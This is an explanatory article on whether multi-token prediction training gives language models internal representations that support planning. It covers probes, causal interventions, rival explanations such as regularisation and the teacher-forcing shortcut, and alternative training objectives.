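# Does training a model to predict the future give it internal representations that support planning, and how can this be tested?

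## What does the claim say?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token. Engineers usually train one by next-token prediction (NTP). They run a large body of text through the network and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next at each position. Some developers now add multi-token prediction (MTP), which trains the network to also predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead. They usually discard the parts that make these extra predictions after training, leaving an ordinary language model that writes one token at a time.

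Supporters hold that training a model to predict several tokens ahead, called multi-token prediction (MTP), gives it internal representations of upcoming text that it can use to plan once trained. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that MTP "may enable the model to pre-plan its representations". *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) states more firmly that predicting several tokens "encourages models to plan several steps ahead". Such statements combine several claims, and evidence for the weakest gives little support to the strongest.

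### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer uses an attention step to bring information from earlier positions into each position, and a small network then transforms the result. No information comes from later positions, so the vector at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$.

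That vector is the hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The lower layers also produce hidden states, which researchers often examine too. If a model has computed anything about the end of a sentence while it is still writing the beginning, that information must be in these vectors, because the network has no other working memory apart from the text itself.

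### The two losses

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the next-token loss is

$$L_1 = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}),$$

where $x_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ tokens. A true next token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum; one to which it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

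During training, the tokens to the right of the bar come from the training text, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. When the finished model generates text, it continues from its own earlier output instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics of NTP often confuse the two situations. A popular criticism is that small errors accumulate: a model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time will make at least one mistake in more than 86% of its 200-token answers. This criticism is about generation, and it assumes that training has already produced an accurate next-token predictor. NTP also doesn't rule out planning in principle, because by the chain rule of probability, a product of next-token probabilities can express any distribution over texts, including texts that only a careful planner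 would write. Whether training finds such a predictor remains an open question.

For MTP the standard formulation comes from Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. Their loss adds up the errors at every offset from 1 to $n$:

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_{1:t}).$$

With $n = 1$ this is the next-token loss again. The terms from $i = 2$ upward are an auxiliary loss, meaning one that engineers add for its effect on what the model learns, and $n$ is its horizon. A shared stack of layers, the trunk $f_s$, computes one hidden state $z_t = f_s(x_{1:t})$. Each offset then has a head of its own, $f_{h_i}$, and all the heads share a last step $f_u$ that turns vectors into scores for the vocabulary:

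$$P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_{1:t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_u(f_{h_i}(z_t))\big).$$

For the text "The cat sat on the mat", with $n = 3$ and, for simplicity, one token per word, the three heads at "cat" have the targets "sat", "on" and "the". The third head has to predict "the" without first receiving "sat on". The errors from all three heads flow back into the trunk, so training pushes $z_t$ towards whatever helps with all three targets. The case for planning depends on this effect. However, each head contains a transformer layer and can do some computing itself, so a good prediction at offset 3 does not guarantee that the trunk's hidden state already held the answer in a usable form. Only the first head is kept for generation.

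### Planning, by way of a taxi

Bachmann and Nagarajan's best-known test, the path-star graph, has the same structure as the following route-finding problem. A taxi stands in a square with two roads out. The left road runs past a mill and over a bridge to the harbour, and the right road runs past a church and a market to the station. Neither has any further junctions. If a passenger asks for the station, the only hard decision is the first turn. To get it right, the driver has to follow each road to its end, or work backwards from the station through the market and the church to the square. After that turn, each stop follows from the one before.

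A model plans when it computes a consequence or goal several steps away and its present choice depends on the result. A driver who always turns right because most passengers want the station is usually correct but isn't planning, because the driver would also turn right for a passenger going to the harbour. A driver who has memorised "station, turn right" does respond to the destination, but isn't planning either, because the driver has computed nothing about the roads. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines planning similarly, as anticipating future steps and computing a global solution before producing any output.

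In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write both that word and a context that suits it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the model has to have settled on "accountant" (or another word that begins with a vowel) before writing the article. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", but this doesn't meet their definition, because the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital. Some earlier work used a weaker test and treated a model as planning if researchers could recover its future words from its hidden states. A model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test even though it needs no plan, because its future outputs are easy to predict from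 its internals at any moment. The accountant case is planning at about the shortest range possible, and most people who say that MTP teaches planning mean planning over a longer range.

### Four claims under one name

The statement that MTP gives models representations for planning can mean any of these:

1. Readability: an observer can read future tokens from the hidden state.
2. Gain from training: the hidden state holds more about future tokens because of the auxiliary loss.
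3. Use: the model uses that information to choose its present output.
4. Comparison: the model compares alternative futures before it chooses.

Testing readability requires a probe, a small model trained to recover some quantity from frozen hidden states, and a baseline for the probe to beat. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why the baseline matters. On general text, its probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies. On rhyming couplets, probes at the line break after a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" were far more often able to recover the rhyme word the model would write, on average eight tokens later. So a model can hold readable information about the future in one kind of text and almost none in another. A well-known limit of probes is that they can also pick up information the network never uses.

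To establish a gain from training, researchers need to take the same measurement on two models that differ only in the auxiliary loss. A striking probe result on an MTP model alone is not enough, because an otherwise identical next-token model might give the same result. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs on an artificial grammar and on path-finding problems. They measured how much information the model's computation on the prompt carried about its later decisions, and concluded that there were "no consistent differences" between the two kinds of model. This is only one study, and its models were small.

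Testing whether a model uses the information in a hidden state requires a causal intervention, which means changing the state and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at a couplet's line break with the one from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the most sensitive layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the completions switched to the inserted rhyme. Almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although probes could read the coming rhyme from the same position. Those two models continued to use the rhyme word at the end of the first line. A probe can therefore read information from a hidden state that the model doesn't use from there, as happened in most of the larger models in this experiment.

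Even the Gemma result falls a little short of planning as defined above, because the experiment measured the last word of the line and not the words leading up to it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count an internal feature that points to a future word as part of a plan only if suppressing the feature removes that word and also changes the next token and at least one token in between.

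Comparison is the most demanding of the four, and the best illustration comes from chess. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the network in the Leela Chess Zero engine that proposes a move from a single board position. In positions with two candidate lines of play, tampering with the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to pick the other, as a system that weighs alternatives should. Finding traces of an alternative is weaker evidence. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that, on problems with two correct paths, their models' internal states carried more information about the correct path not taken than about a decoy. The alternative was therefore present, but a model could represent both paths and still choose between them by a fixed rule, without comparing them.

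Not every item on the list builds on the one before it. Readability, use and comparison describe a finished model, whereas the gain from training concerns where its abilities came from. A model trained only to predict the next token might compare futures very well, in which case MTP would not explain that ability. Anyone claiming that the auxiliary loss produces planning therefore has to run the interventions on both models in a matched pair.

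### Why a better score settles none of this

NVIDIA's engineers found that MTP improved benchmark scores by about 2.4% on average in a model with 8 billion active parameters. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* attributes the gain partly to better multi-step reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) similarly infers from lower validation loss and higher benchmark accuracy that the model's representations "capture multi-step dependencies". But benchmarks measure only whether outputs are correct, and very different computations can produce the same output.

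Researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It finished with "rabbit", and interventions showed that it had selected the word before it began the line. Nainani and colleagues later gave the same prompt to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which finished with "habit". Both models would pass a rhyming benchmark, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that Gemma had planned its rhyme. Its features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word.

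A model can also predict accurately without representing the problem well. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on models trained on taxi journeys through Manhattan. The models predicted the next step almost perfectly, but their hidden states often failed to encode the street network, and small disturbances disrupted their routes. Conversely, a model could have representations that support planning and still not score higher on a benchmark. Gloeckle and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on six standard natural-language benchmarks. The model trained to predict two tokens at a time only matched the next-token baseline, and the one trained to predict four did somewhat worse. Those benchmarks mostly require a model to choose among ready-made answers,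 so the result is weak evidence against planning.

### The rival explanations

If MTP improves a model without teaching it to plan, the improvement may come from regularisation, which reduces overfitting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of overfitting in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model of 150 million parameters for a hundred passes over just 75 million tokens of web text. The loss on text outside the training set fell to 4.015 by the sixteenth pass, then rose for the rest of training as the model memorised its training text.

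Regularisation is any constraint or noise in training that reduces overfitting. A common form is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters towards zero. Chen and colleagues treat predicting later tokens as another form: it gives the model a harder and more varied task on the same text, which delays memorisation. On this view, the future tokens matter because they are hard to fit, and another source of difficulty might work as well. In the experiments of *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), stronger weight decay made models worse whenever they saw each text only once, and began to help when data ran short. If multi-token prediction works in the same way, its benefits should also depend on the model seeing the same text repeatedly.

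A second explanation is that MTP removes a shortcut. Under teacher forcing, a model learning to name the taxi's second stop has already been given the correct first one. Given "church", it can look up which place comes next along the road, and it can get every later stop right this way without finding the route. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. An MTP head that must name the market while the taxi is still in the square cannot use this shortcut. That may be the whole benefit of MTP, in which case any other way of withholding the earlier answers would work too. Huang and colleagues doubt this. They built a tree-shaped task in which every stop is a junction, so that the shortcut fails throughout, and MTP still beat NTP in most settings. The shortcut explanation competes less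 directly with planning than regularisation does, because a model that loses its shortcut may learn to plan as a result.

The remaining explanations are that the two models may differ in parameters, compute or tuning. Extra heads add both parameters and compute. Gloeckle and colleagues offset the added parameters by removing one layer from the trunk for every layer they added in heads, which leaves the MTP model shallower than the baseline once the extra heads are removed. Tuning is harder to equalise. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained next-token models on 200 million tokens of web text and found that, with the customary weight decay of 0.1, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The best weight decay for both was 3.2, and with properly tuned settings the larger model did better. If someone had added an auxiliary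 loss to the badly tuned model and seen it recover, they would have attributed the improvement to the new loss, although changing the weight decay alone could have produced it.

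## Why might predicting later tokens change what a model computes now?

The claims that MTP teaches planning and that it reduces overfitting both go back to one sentence in *ProphetNet* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2020). Qi and colleagues trained a model for tasks such as summarising news articles to predict the next $n$ tokens at every step. They wrote that this pushes the model to plan ahead and keeps it from "overfitting on strong local correlations". A local correlation is a pair such as "New York", where "York" is a good guess after "New" whatever the article is about. Such correlations are usually stronger than those between distant parts of a text, and NTP does not explicitly encourage a model to learn the distant ones. Qi and colleagues argued that NTP models therefore overfit word combinations and underfit the overall structure, so their output is fluent from word to word but lacks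 direction.

ProphetNet's loss has the same form as $L_n$, with an adjustable weight on each offset. Qi and colleagues used $n = 2$ and equal weights in pre-training. They wrote that the extra terms force the hidden states to hold information useful for later tokens. ProphetNet's higher summarisation scores can't confirm this, because less overfitting would also raise them.

Gloeckle and colleagues credit ProphetNet with both ideas. In a section titled "Why does it work? Some speculation", they offer two arguments for why multi-token prediction (MTP) should work, one based on counting loss terms and the other on information theory.

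### Counting the loss terms

Some tokens constrain what comes after them. Gloeckle and colleagues call these choice points, such as the final answer to a question or a particular line of code. Other choices, such as which synonym to use or what to name a variable, have little effect on what follows.

Take a text that lists the stops of a taxi ride, one token each: depot, gate, square, mill, bridge, harbour. At the square the taxi could have gone to the church instead, but every other stop follows from the one before. With $n = 3$, the model has these targets, with the hard ones in bold:

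| Position | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot | gate | square | **mill** |
| gate | square | **mill** | **bridge** |
| square | **mill** | **bridge** | **harbour** |

The bridge is easy to predict from the mill but hard to predict from the gate, because the taxi hasn't turned yet. If the model predicts the next $n$ tokens from each position, the turn produces $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ hard terms, which is six for $n = 3$. NTP has only one. If the writer could equally have written "gateway" for "gate", that choice affects only the $n$ terms that predict that word, one from each of the $n$ positions before it. With $n = 3$, the turn therefore affects six terms and the synonym three, whereas under NTP each affects one. In general, the weight of a choice point relative to a synonym grows by a factor of $(n+1)/2$.

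The effect of the additional terms depends on their number and on how much the earlier text reveals about the destination. If an earlier line says that the passenger wants to go to the harbour, a model that works out the route at the depot can lower all six terms, so the extra weight favours planning. If the text gives no hint, the model can't do better than even odds at any position up to the square, however much it computes, and the extra terms mostly add noise.

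In *AdaMTP*, Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried nearly the opposite of the approach that the choice-point argument supports. They added extra heads to three existing models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and, during fine-tuning, dropped the loss terms that reached across a sudden rise in the model's uncertainty. In the taxi example, this would remove the hard terms at the depot and the gate and keep those at the square. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the models trained this way scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than those trained with every term. This is evidence against the choice-point argument, but only for brief fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Dropping terms also reduces the total weight of the extra losses, which may explain some of the improvement.

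### The information argument

Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it, both given the text so far. The entropy of $X$, written $H(X)$, measures in bits how uncertain $X$ is. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of one bit. No model can have an average next-token loss below $H(X)$. If the model has two heads, one predicting $X$ and the other predicting $Y$, the lowest possible total loss is $H(X) + H(Y)$.

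The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is the same in both directions. Writing $H(X \mid Y)$ for the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known,

$$H(X) = H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y), \qquad H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y).$$

Adding the two gives

$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X \mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X).$$

The last term also appears in next-token prediction, as the loss one position later, so Gloeckle and colleagues drop it. The remaining terms equal the minimum next-token loss plus a second $I(X;Y)$. They conclude that multi-token prediction puts more weight on tokens that matter for the rest of the text.

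At the square, with no hint about the destination, $X$ is equally likely to be the mill or the church, and $X$ determines whether $Y$ is the bridge or the market. By contrast, a writer who picks "big" or "large" at random writes "house" next either way.

| | $H(X \mid Y)$ | $I(X;Y)$ | $H(Y \mid X)$ | Next-token floor | Two-token floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
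| Synonym | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both choices cost one bit under NTP, but the turn costs twice as much as the synonym once the model predicts two tokens.

But a floor is the part of the loss that training can't remove. It depends on the text and not on the model's parameters, so it contributes nothing to the average gradient. If a model gives even odds to the two stops after the square, its loss is already at the two-bit floor, and on average the second bit does nothing to improve the model.

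Gloeckle and colleagues recognise that the argument needs a version for the actual loss, and they supply one in an appendix. Let $q$ be the model's joint distribution over $X$ and $Y$. Write $C(X)$ for the cross-entropy, which is the model's average loss on $X$, and $C(X \mid Y)$ for its average loss on $X$ when $Y$ is given. For any single pair of tokens, the definition of conditional probability gives

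$$-\log q(x) = -\log q(x \mid y) + \log \frac{q(x,y)}{q(x)\,q(y)}.$$

Averaging over the data, doing the same for $y$ and adding the results yields

$$C(X) + C(Y) = C(X \mid Y) + 2\,R(X;Y) + C(Y \mid X),$$

where $R(X;Y)$, the relative mutual information, is the average of the last logarithm above. This looks like the earlier result with real losses in place of floors. But $q(x,y)$ cancels out of the sum, so the equation holds for every joint distribution that has the given $q(x)$ and $q(y)$, and independent heads supply only those two.

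Two joint distributions for the stops after the square can have the same two-token loss there, even though only one has the roads right. In the linked distribution, the bridge always follows the mill and the market always follows the church. The unlinked one treats the two stops as separate coin tosses. The right-hand side is $0 + 2 \times 1 + 0$ for the linked distribution and $1 + 2 \times 0 + 1$ for the unlinked one, so both come to two bits. Only the ordinary next-token loss, one stop later, differs between them. Gloeckle and colleagues interpret a small relative mutual information as a sign that the model has exploited the connection between $X$ and $Y$, yet here it is zero for the distribution that ignores the connection. The appendix proves that one can write the loss with this term doubled, but not that training strengthens what the term measures.

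### What reaches the trunk

A more direct approach is to examine the gradient itself, as Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, did. Let $p$ be an extra head's prediction for some later token, $x$ the vector that marks the true token, and $W$ the output matrix that all heads share. Let $q$ now be the model's own next-token prediction for the same token, which it makes a few positions later, after seeing the tokens in between. The gradient at the head's hidden state splits exactly into two parts:

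$$W^\top(p - x) = W^\top(p - q) + W^\top(q - x).$$

The part with $p - q$ pulls the early prediction towards the later, better-informed one. For example, when the head at the gate predicts the bridge, $q$ is the prediction made at the mill, after the taxi has turned. The planning argument depends on this kind of pressure. The part with $q - x$, the residual, contains the later prediction's error and the randomness in which token came next.

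In models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the residual made up about 80% of the extra gradient reaching the trunk, and its signal-to-noise ratio was about a quarter of that of the other part, the pull towards the later prediction. Teoh also moved the trunk's hidden state a small step along each part and measured the next-token loss again. The step along the pull lowered the loss, while the step along the residual raised it. These tests held the output layer fixed, and real training also depends on the optimiser, but the results suggest that most of the extra gradient standard MTP sends to the trunk has little to do with foresight.

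Foresight could still be useful, as Gloeckle and colleagues illustrate with a line from Hölderlin: "Wie konnten auch Worte meiner durstenden Seele genügen?" (roughly, "How could words be enough for my thirsty soul?"). The final verb, "genügen", takes the dative case, which determines the endings of "meiner" and "durstenden". A writer therefore has to choose the verb, or at least its case, before writing "meiner". If each word is one token, a model with $n = 4$ is trained at "Worte" to predict all four remaining words, which pushes the trunk to make the verb available when the model chooses the ending of "meiner". Gloeckle and colleagues also suggest that later layers could use such a forecast to reject a next token that leads to a bad continuation.

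They accept that a next-token model with enough capacity can do this as well. Next-token training already encourages it, because getting the ending right lowers the loss and attention carries gradients from later losses back to earlier positions. The extra targets also add no new information about which texts are likely. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) points out that a next-token model already implies a distribution for every later token, obtained by summing over all possible tokens in between. With a vocabulary of 32,000, predicting two tokens ahead means summing over 32,000 cases, and predicting three ahead means about a billion. MTP trains the network to approximate that sum in a single pass. The defensible claim is therefore that MTP makes looking ahead easier to learn. Huang and colleagues propose that this could happen on path-finding tasks through a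 cleaner training signal, which they call gradient decoupling.

### Forecasting in the heads

Even if MTP makes a network better at forecasting, the improvement may be in the discarded heads, since each head in Gloeckle and colleagues' design has its own transformer layer. In DeepSeek-V3, each extra module combines the hidden states with the true intermediate tokens and passes the whole sequence through another transformer block. Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) argue in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* that such a module can compute the later token from the history, so the trunk has less need to store it. ProphetNet uses even more computation for the extra predictions, running them through every layer of the decoder. But they share weights with the main computation, so training them also changes the model that remains.

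If this objection is right, weaker heads should change the trunk more. Comparing transformer heads with linear heads could test this, because a linear head has a single layer and can only read out what the hidden state already contains in a simple form. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (2025) describes both designs. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each linear head adds 65 million, whereas a transformer head takes its layer from the trunk, which becomes 51 million parameters smaller. Any difference between the two designs could therefore come from the size of the trunk.

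### Separate guesses

Ahn and colleagues also object that independent heads learn only each later token's marginal distribution, meaning its probabilities alone, and not which tokens go together. At the gate, with no destination given, one head can correctly assign even odds to mill and church, and another can do the same for bridge and market. Sampling from the two heads separately would produce an impossible route half the time.

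Their example starts with four random bits. The next three bits repeat the first three if the fourth is 1, and flip them if it is 0. After the third bit, every later bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so independent heads at that position can predict each one as well as possible from a hidden state that has kept none of the first three bits. Predicting the whole continuation jointly would require all three. The network can still recover them at the next position by attention. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a transformer trained on next-token prediction has no need to compress the past into each hidden state, because attention can look up past tokens whenever they matter.

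The objection no longer applies once the fourth bit has appeared, because the continuation is then certain and predicting each bit separately requires all the information that predicting them together would. Independent heads should therefore help most where the prompt determines the answer, such as finding a route to a named destination, and least in open-ended writing, where many continuations are possible.

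### The price at the next token

A hidden state has a fixed size and a trunk has a fixed number of layers, so using some of that capacity for later tokens may make the model worse at predicting the next one. *KORMo* (2025), the report on an open Korean language model, gives this explanation for a small model that did worse with MTP than with NTP. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) proposes that exact later tokens are too hard a target. In a transformer with 16 million parameters and 16 heads, the loss was higher and fell more slowly for more distant tokens. That alone doesn't show harm, because distant tokens are also more uncertain, so no model could avoid part of their higher loss.

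*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) defines "anticipation cost" as the rise in next-token loss divided by the gain in a probe's accuracy at reading later tokens from the hidden state. In its experiments, methods that made later tokens more readable generally predicted the next token less well, and the anticipation cost varied by two orders of magnitude between methods. Linear heads damaged next-token prediction less than transformer heads did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak heads leave more of the computation to the trunk. However, the models with linear heads also trained on more text.

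If limited capacity is why predicting later tokens makes next-token prediction worse, the effect should grow with the horizon and shrink as models get larger. Ahn and colleagues found the expected growth in a model with 162 million parameters, using heads that receive the true intermediate tokens. Its next-token loss was 3.062 when it predicted only the next token, and 3.100, 3.110 and 3.119 when it also predicted one, two and four further tokens. In Teoh's results, multi-token prediction raised perplexity, a measure of next-token error, by 4.9% at 167 million parameters but only 3.0% at 1.2 billion.

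Noise in the gradient may also contribute to the gap with next-token prediction (NTP). Teoh tested this by removing the residual from what reaches the heads and the trunk. This closed almost half of the gap in the largest model but about 4% in the smallest, where most of the gap must come from capacity or something else.

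## What about the future can a model be trained to predict?

Researchers have trained models to predict exact later tokens, the order in which tokens will appear, a summary of the text to come, and their own later hidden states. The information available to the predicting module matters as much as the target. If the module can search the earlier text, or if training supplies the true tokens between the current position and the target, the trunk needs to store less.

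To illustrate this with the taxi ride, suppose the text now lists the roads in a jumbled order (church to market, bridge to harbour, mill to bridge and so on) before narrating the ride stop by stop. The roads change from text to text, so the model can't memorise them. Unless stated otherwise, the text names no destination, so the stop after the square is equally likely to be the mill or the church. As before, $z_t$ is the trunk's hidden state at position $t$.

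### Exact tokens

In the parallel design of Gloeckle and colleagues, the heads' scores for the whole vocabulary take up most of the memory. The training program therefore runs one head forward and backward, adds its gradient to a running total at the trunk, and deletes its scores before starting the next head. With four heads and a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds 32,000 scores per position at a time instead of 128,000, and training takes no longer. Developers can keep the extra heads after training to draft several tokens at once, which the model then checks in a single pass. Drafting this way made a 7-billion-parameter model three times as fast at writing code.

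Because the heads predict each stop separately, $z_t$ doesn't have to record which stops belong together. Each head can also use attention to get information from earlier positions, so $z_t$ doesn't even have to contain the probabilities for later stops.

DeepSeek-V3's modules learn which future tokens belong together because they work in sequence. To predict the token two places ahead, a module takes the hidden state $z_t$ and the embedding of the true next token (the vector that represents it). It normalises both, joins them and projects the result back to the width of a hidden state. It does this at every position and runs the whole sequence through a transformer block, and the model's ordinary output layer then produces the probabilities. A further module would take this module's output and the embedding of the following true token. The training loss is the next-token loss plus a weighted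 average of the modules' losses. DeepSeek-V3 was trained to predict only one additional token, according to Czinczoll and colleagues, and can run without the module after training.

At the square, this module receives "mill" and can again use the Clever Hans shortcut, finding "bridge" in the road list by attention, so $z_t$ doesn't need to contain that road.

Joint multi-token prediction (JTP), the method of Ahn and colleagues, also supplies the true intermediate tokens but cuts off access to the earlier text. Its loss is

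$$-\log P(x_{t+1}\mid z_t)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log P(x_{t+1+i}\mid z_t,\,x_{t+1:t+i}),$$

where $D$ is the number of further tokens and $\lambda$ sets their weight. A small module called Fetch adds a scaled copy of $z_t$ to the embedding of each intermediate token and applies one attention layer to these few vectors alone. Everything about the earlier text has to come through $z_t$. To predict "bridge" after "mill" and "market" after "church", the hidden state at the square must therefore contain both roads. Fetch is also cheap. In a model of 10.7 million parameters it added 0.6 million, whether it predicted three further tokens or eight, while parallel heads added 2.4 and 5.3 million.

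But a hidden state can store the roads without encoding a route. Suppose the text names the station as the destination. A parallel head that predicts two places ahead must produce "market" without first receiving "church", so some part of the network must have computed the route. Fetch does receive "church", so a hidden state that stored only a compact list of the roads would be enough for it. When there are many roads and the hidden state is small, storing the one correct route may be easier than storing every road, so training may indirectly favor a trunk that finds the route.

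MuToR, the method in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025), trains a model to predict later tokens without extra heads. It inserts a special token called a register after each ordinary token of the training text. For each text it draws a random offset $d$, up to a set maximum, and every register must predict the token $d$ places after the ordinary token it follows. All registers share one learned embedding, so only a register's position number indicates the offset. This number is the same as that of the token just before the target. With $d = 3$, the register after "gate" has the position number of "mill" and must predict "bridge". Registers can attend to earlier ordinary tokens, but ordinary tokens can't attend to registers, so developers can delete the registers after training without changing the model's output.

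MuToR doesn't need more compute for a longer horizon, but its training sequences are nearly twice as long. Each register passes through every layer of the network and can do a lot of computation itself. It uses the intermediate layers at earlier positions but never their final output. The extra loss can therefore change the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token, only indirectly, through the layers below and shared parameters.

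### The order of upcoming tokens

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* presents token order prediction (TOP), which trains a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear instead of predicting their exact positions. For every token in the vocabulary, the algorithm finds the distance $d$ to its next appearance. If $d$ is at most the window size $W$, the token scores $W - d$; otherwise it scores minus infinity. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and a second output layer learns to reproduce these shares from $z_t$. Training adds this layer's loss to the next-token loss, and developers remove the layer afterwards.

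Suppose $W = 4$ and the taxi goes from the square to the mill, the bridge and the harbour, then back onto the bridge. The target is as follows:

| Token | Distance to next appearance | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| mill | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| bridge | 2 | 2 | 0.24 |
| harbour | 3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| all others | none in the window | $-\infty$ | 0 |

The bridge's second appearance adds nothing. A new place as the fourth stop would have scored 0 and received a share of 0.03.

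In the main training runs, the window was as long as the training sequence, but the effective horizon is much shorter because each further step divides a token's share of the target by $e$, about 2.7, whatever the window size. If no token repeats, all the tokens more than five places ahead together get less than 1% of the target. TOP is therefore close to a version of MTP that weights the nearest tokens most heavily. It doesn't teach the model which stops belong together either, since the best forecast at the square is the average of the two possible rankings.

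TOP does make the trunk do more of the prediction, because its extra output layer is linear and can't attend to earlier tokens. It also adds little computation. With a hidden state of width $D$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the extra layer adds $2DV$ operations per token, while parallel heads that predict $N$ tokens add $(N-1)(24D^2 + 2DV)$. For $D = 4{,}096$, $V = 32{,}000$ and $N = 4$, that is about 0.26 billion operations for TOP and 2 billion for the parallel heads, although removing layers from the trunk offsets part of what the parallel heads add.

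### A summary of the text to come

A passage a hundred tokens away may matter more than the next four tokens, but using a separate head to predict each token that far ahead would be impractical. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, instead train a single extra head to predict a summary of the later text. They call this future summary prediction (FSP) and try two kinds of summary.

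The handcrafted summary lists which tokens appear between positions $t+2$ and $t+\tau$, without their order. The head predicts, separately for each vocabulary token, the probability that it appears, and the loss can weight distinctive words more than common ones. Mahajan and colleagues used windows of 12 and 100 tokens. A long window includes the end of the ride, but it may also include the next passenger's ride, whose stops nobody could predict from the square.

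The learned summary comes from a second language model, which runs from right to left and predicts each token from the text after it. Its hidden state should keep whatever in the later text helps to identify the token just before. At the square, "bridge" reveals "mill", but the next passenger's ride doesn't help to identify it. The main model's extra head then learns to match this hidden state by minimizing the squared distance between the two vectors. The reverse model is as large as the main one and trains for as many steps, so this version roughly doubles the training compute. Both the reverse model and the extra head can be discarded after training.

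When several futures are possible, the prediction that minimizes expected squared distance is their average. At the square, this is a vector midway between the summaries of the harbour route and the station route, and it may describe neither. If the text names the station, the summary becomes predictable, and the network has to work out the route to predict it. The extra head contains a transformer block, so it may do part of this computation itself.

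### Hidden states and belief states

The remaining methods aim at a belief state, meaning a summary $b_t$ of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does:

$$P(x_{t+1:T}\mid b_t) = P(x_{t+1:T}\mid x_{1:t}).$$

At the square, a belief state must represent the whole of both roads, while a next-token predictor only needs to give "mill" and "church" equal probability. Hu and colleagues proved that neither next-token prediction nor parallel multi-token prediction guarantees a belief state, because for each there is some distribution of texts and some model of that kind whose output head doesn't receive one. Such models might still form belief states in other cases. The result also concerns only a single vector, and attention may still retrieve the missing information from earlier positions.

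Teoh and colleagues prove that JTP forms a belief state if its horizon is long enough that the distribution of the tokens within it determines everything after them. If JTP predicts only two tokens at the square, $z_t$ has to link the mill to the bridge but not the bridge to the harbour. In a long document, a detail may first matter thousands of tokens later, so a short horizon can miss it.

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by adding a second transformer that reads backwards. The Belief State Transformer (BST) splits a text into a beginning and an ending, with a gap between them. The forward transformer turns the beginning into one vector, and the backward transformer turns the ending into another. An output head uses both vectors to predict the first and last tokens of the gap. When the ending is empty, the last token of the gap is the last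 token of the text. Given that token as the ending, the head has to predict the one before it, and so on until the gap is filled. The forward vector must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct every possible future.

BST takes a lot of compute to train because the number of ways to split a text grows with the square of its length. When Teoh and colleagues timed models built on a 1.3-billion-parameter trunk, BST trained 71% slower than NTP, even though they used only a tenth of the splits. BST also had almost twice as many parameters during training. The forward transformer can generate text on its own, but Hu and colleagues' method also uses the backward transformer to score the result.

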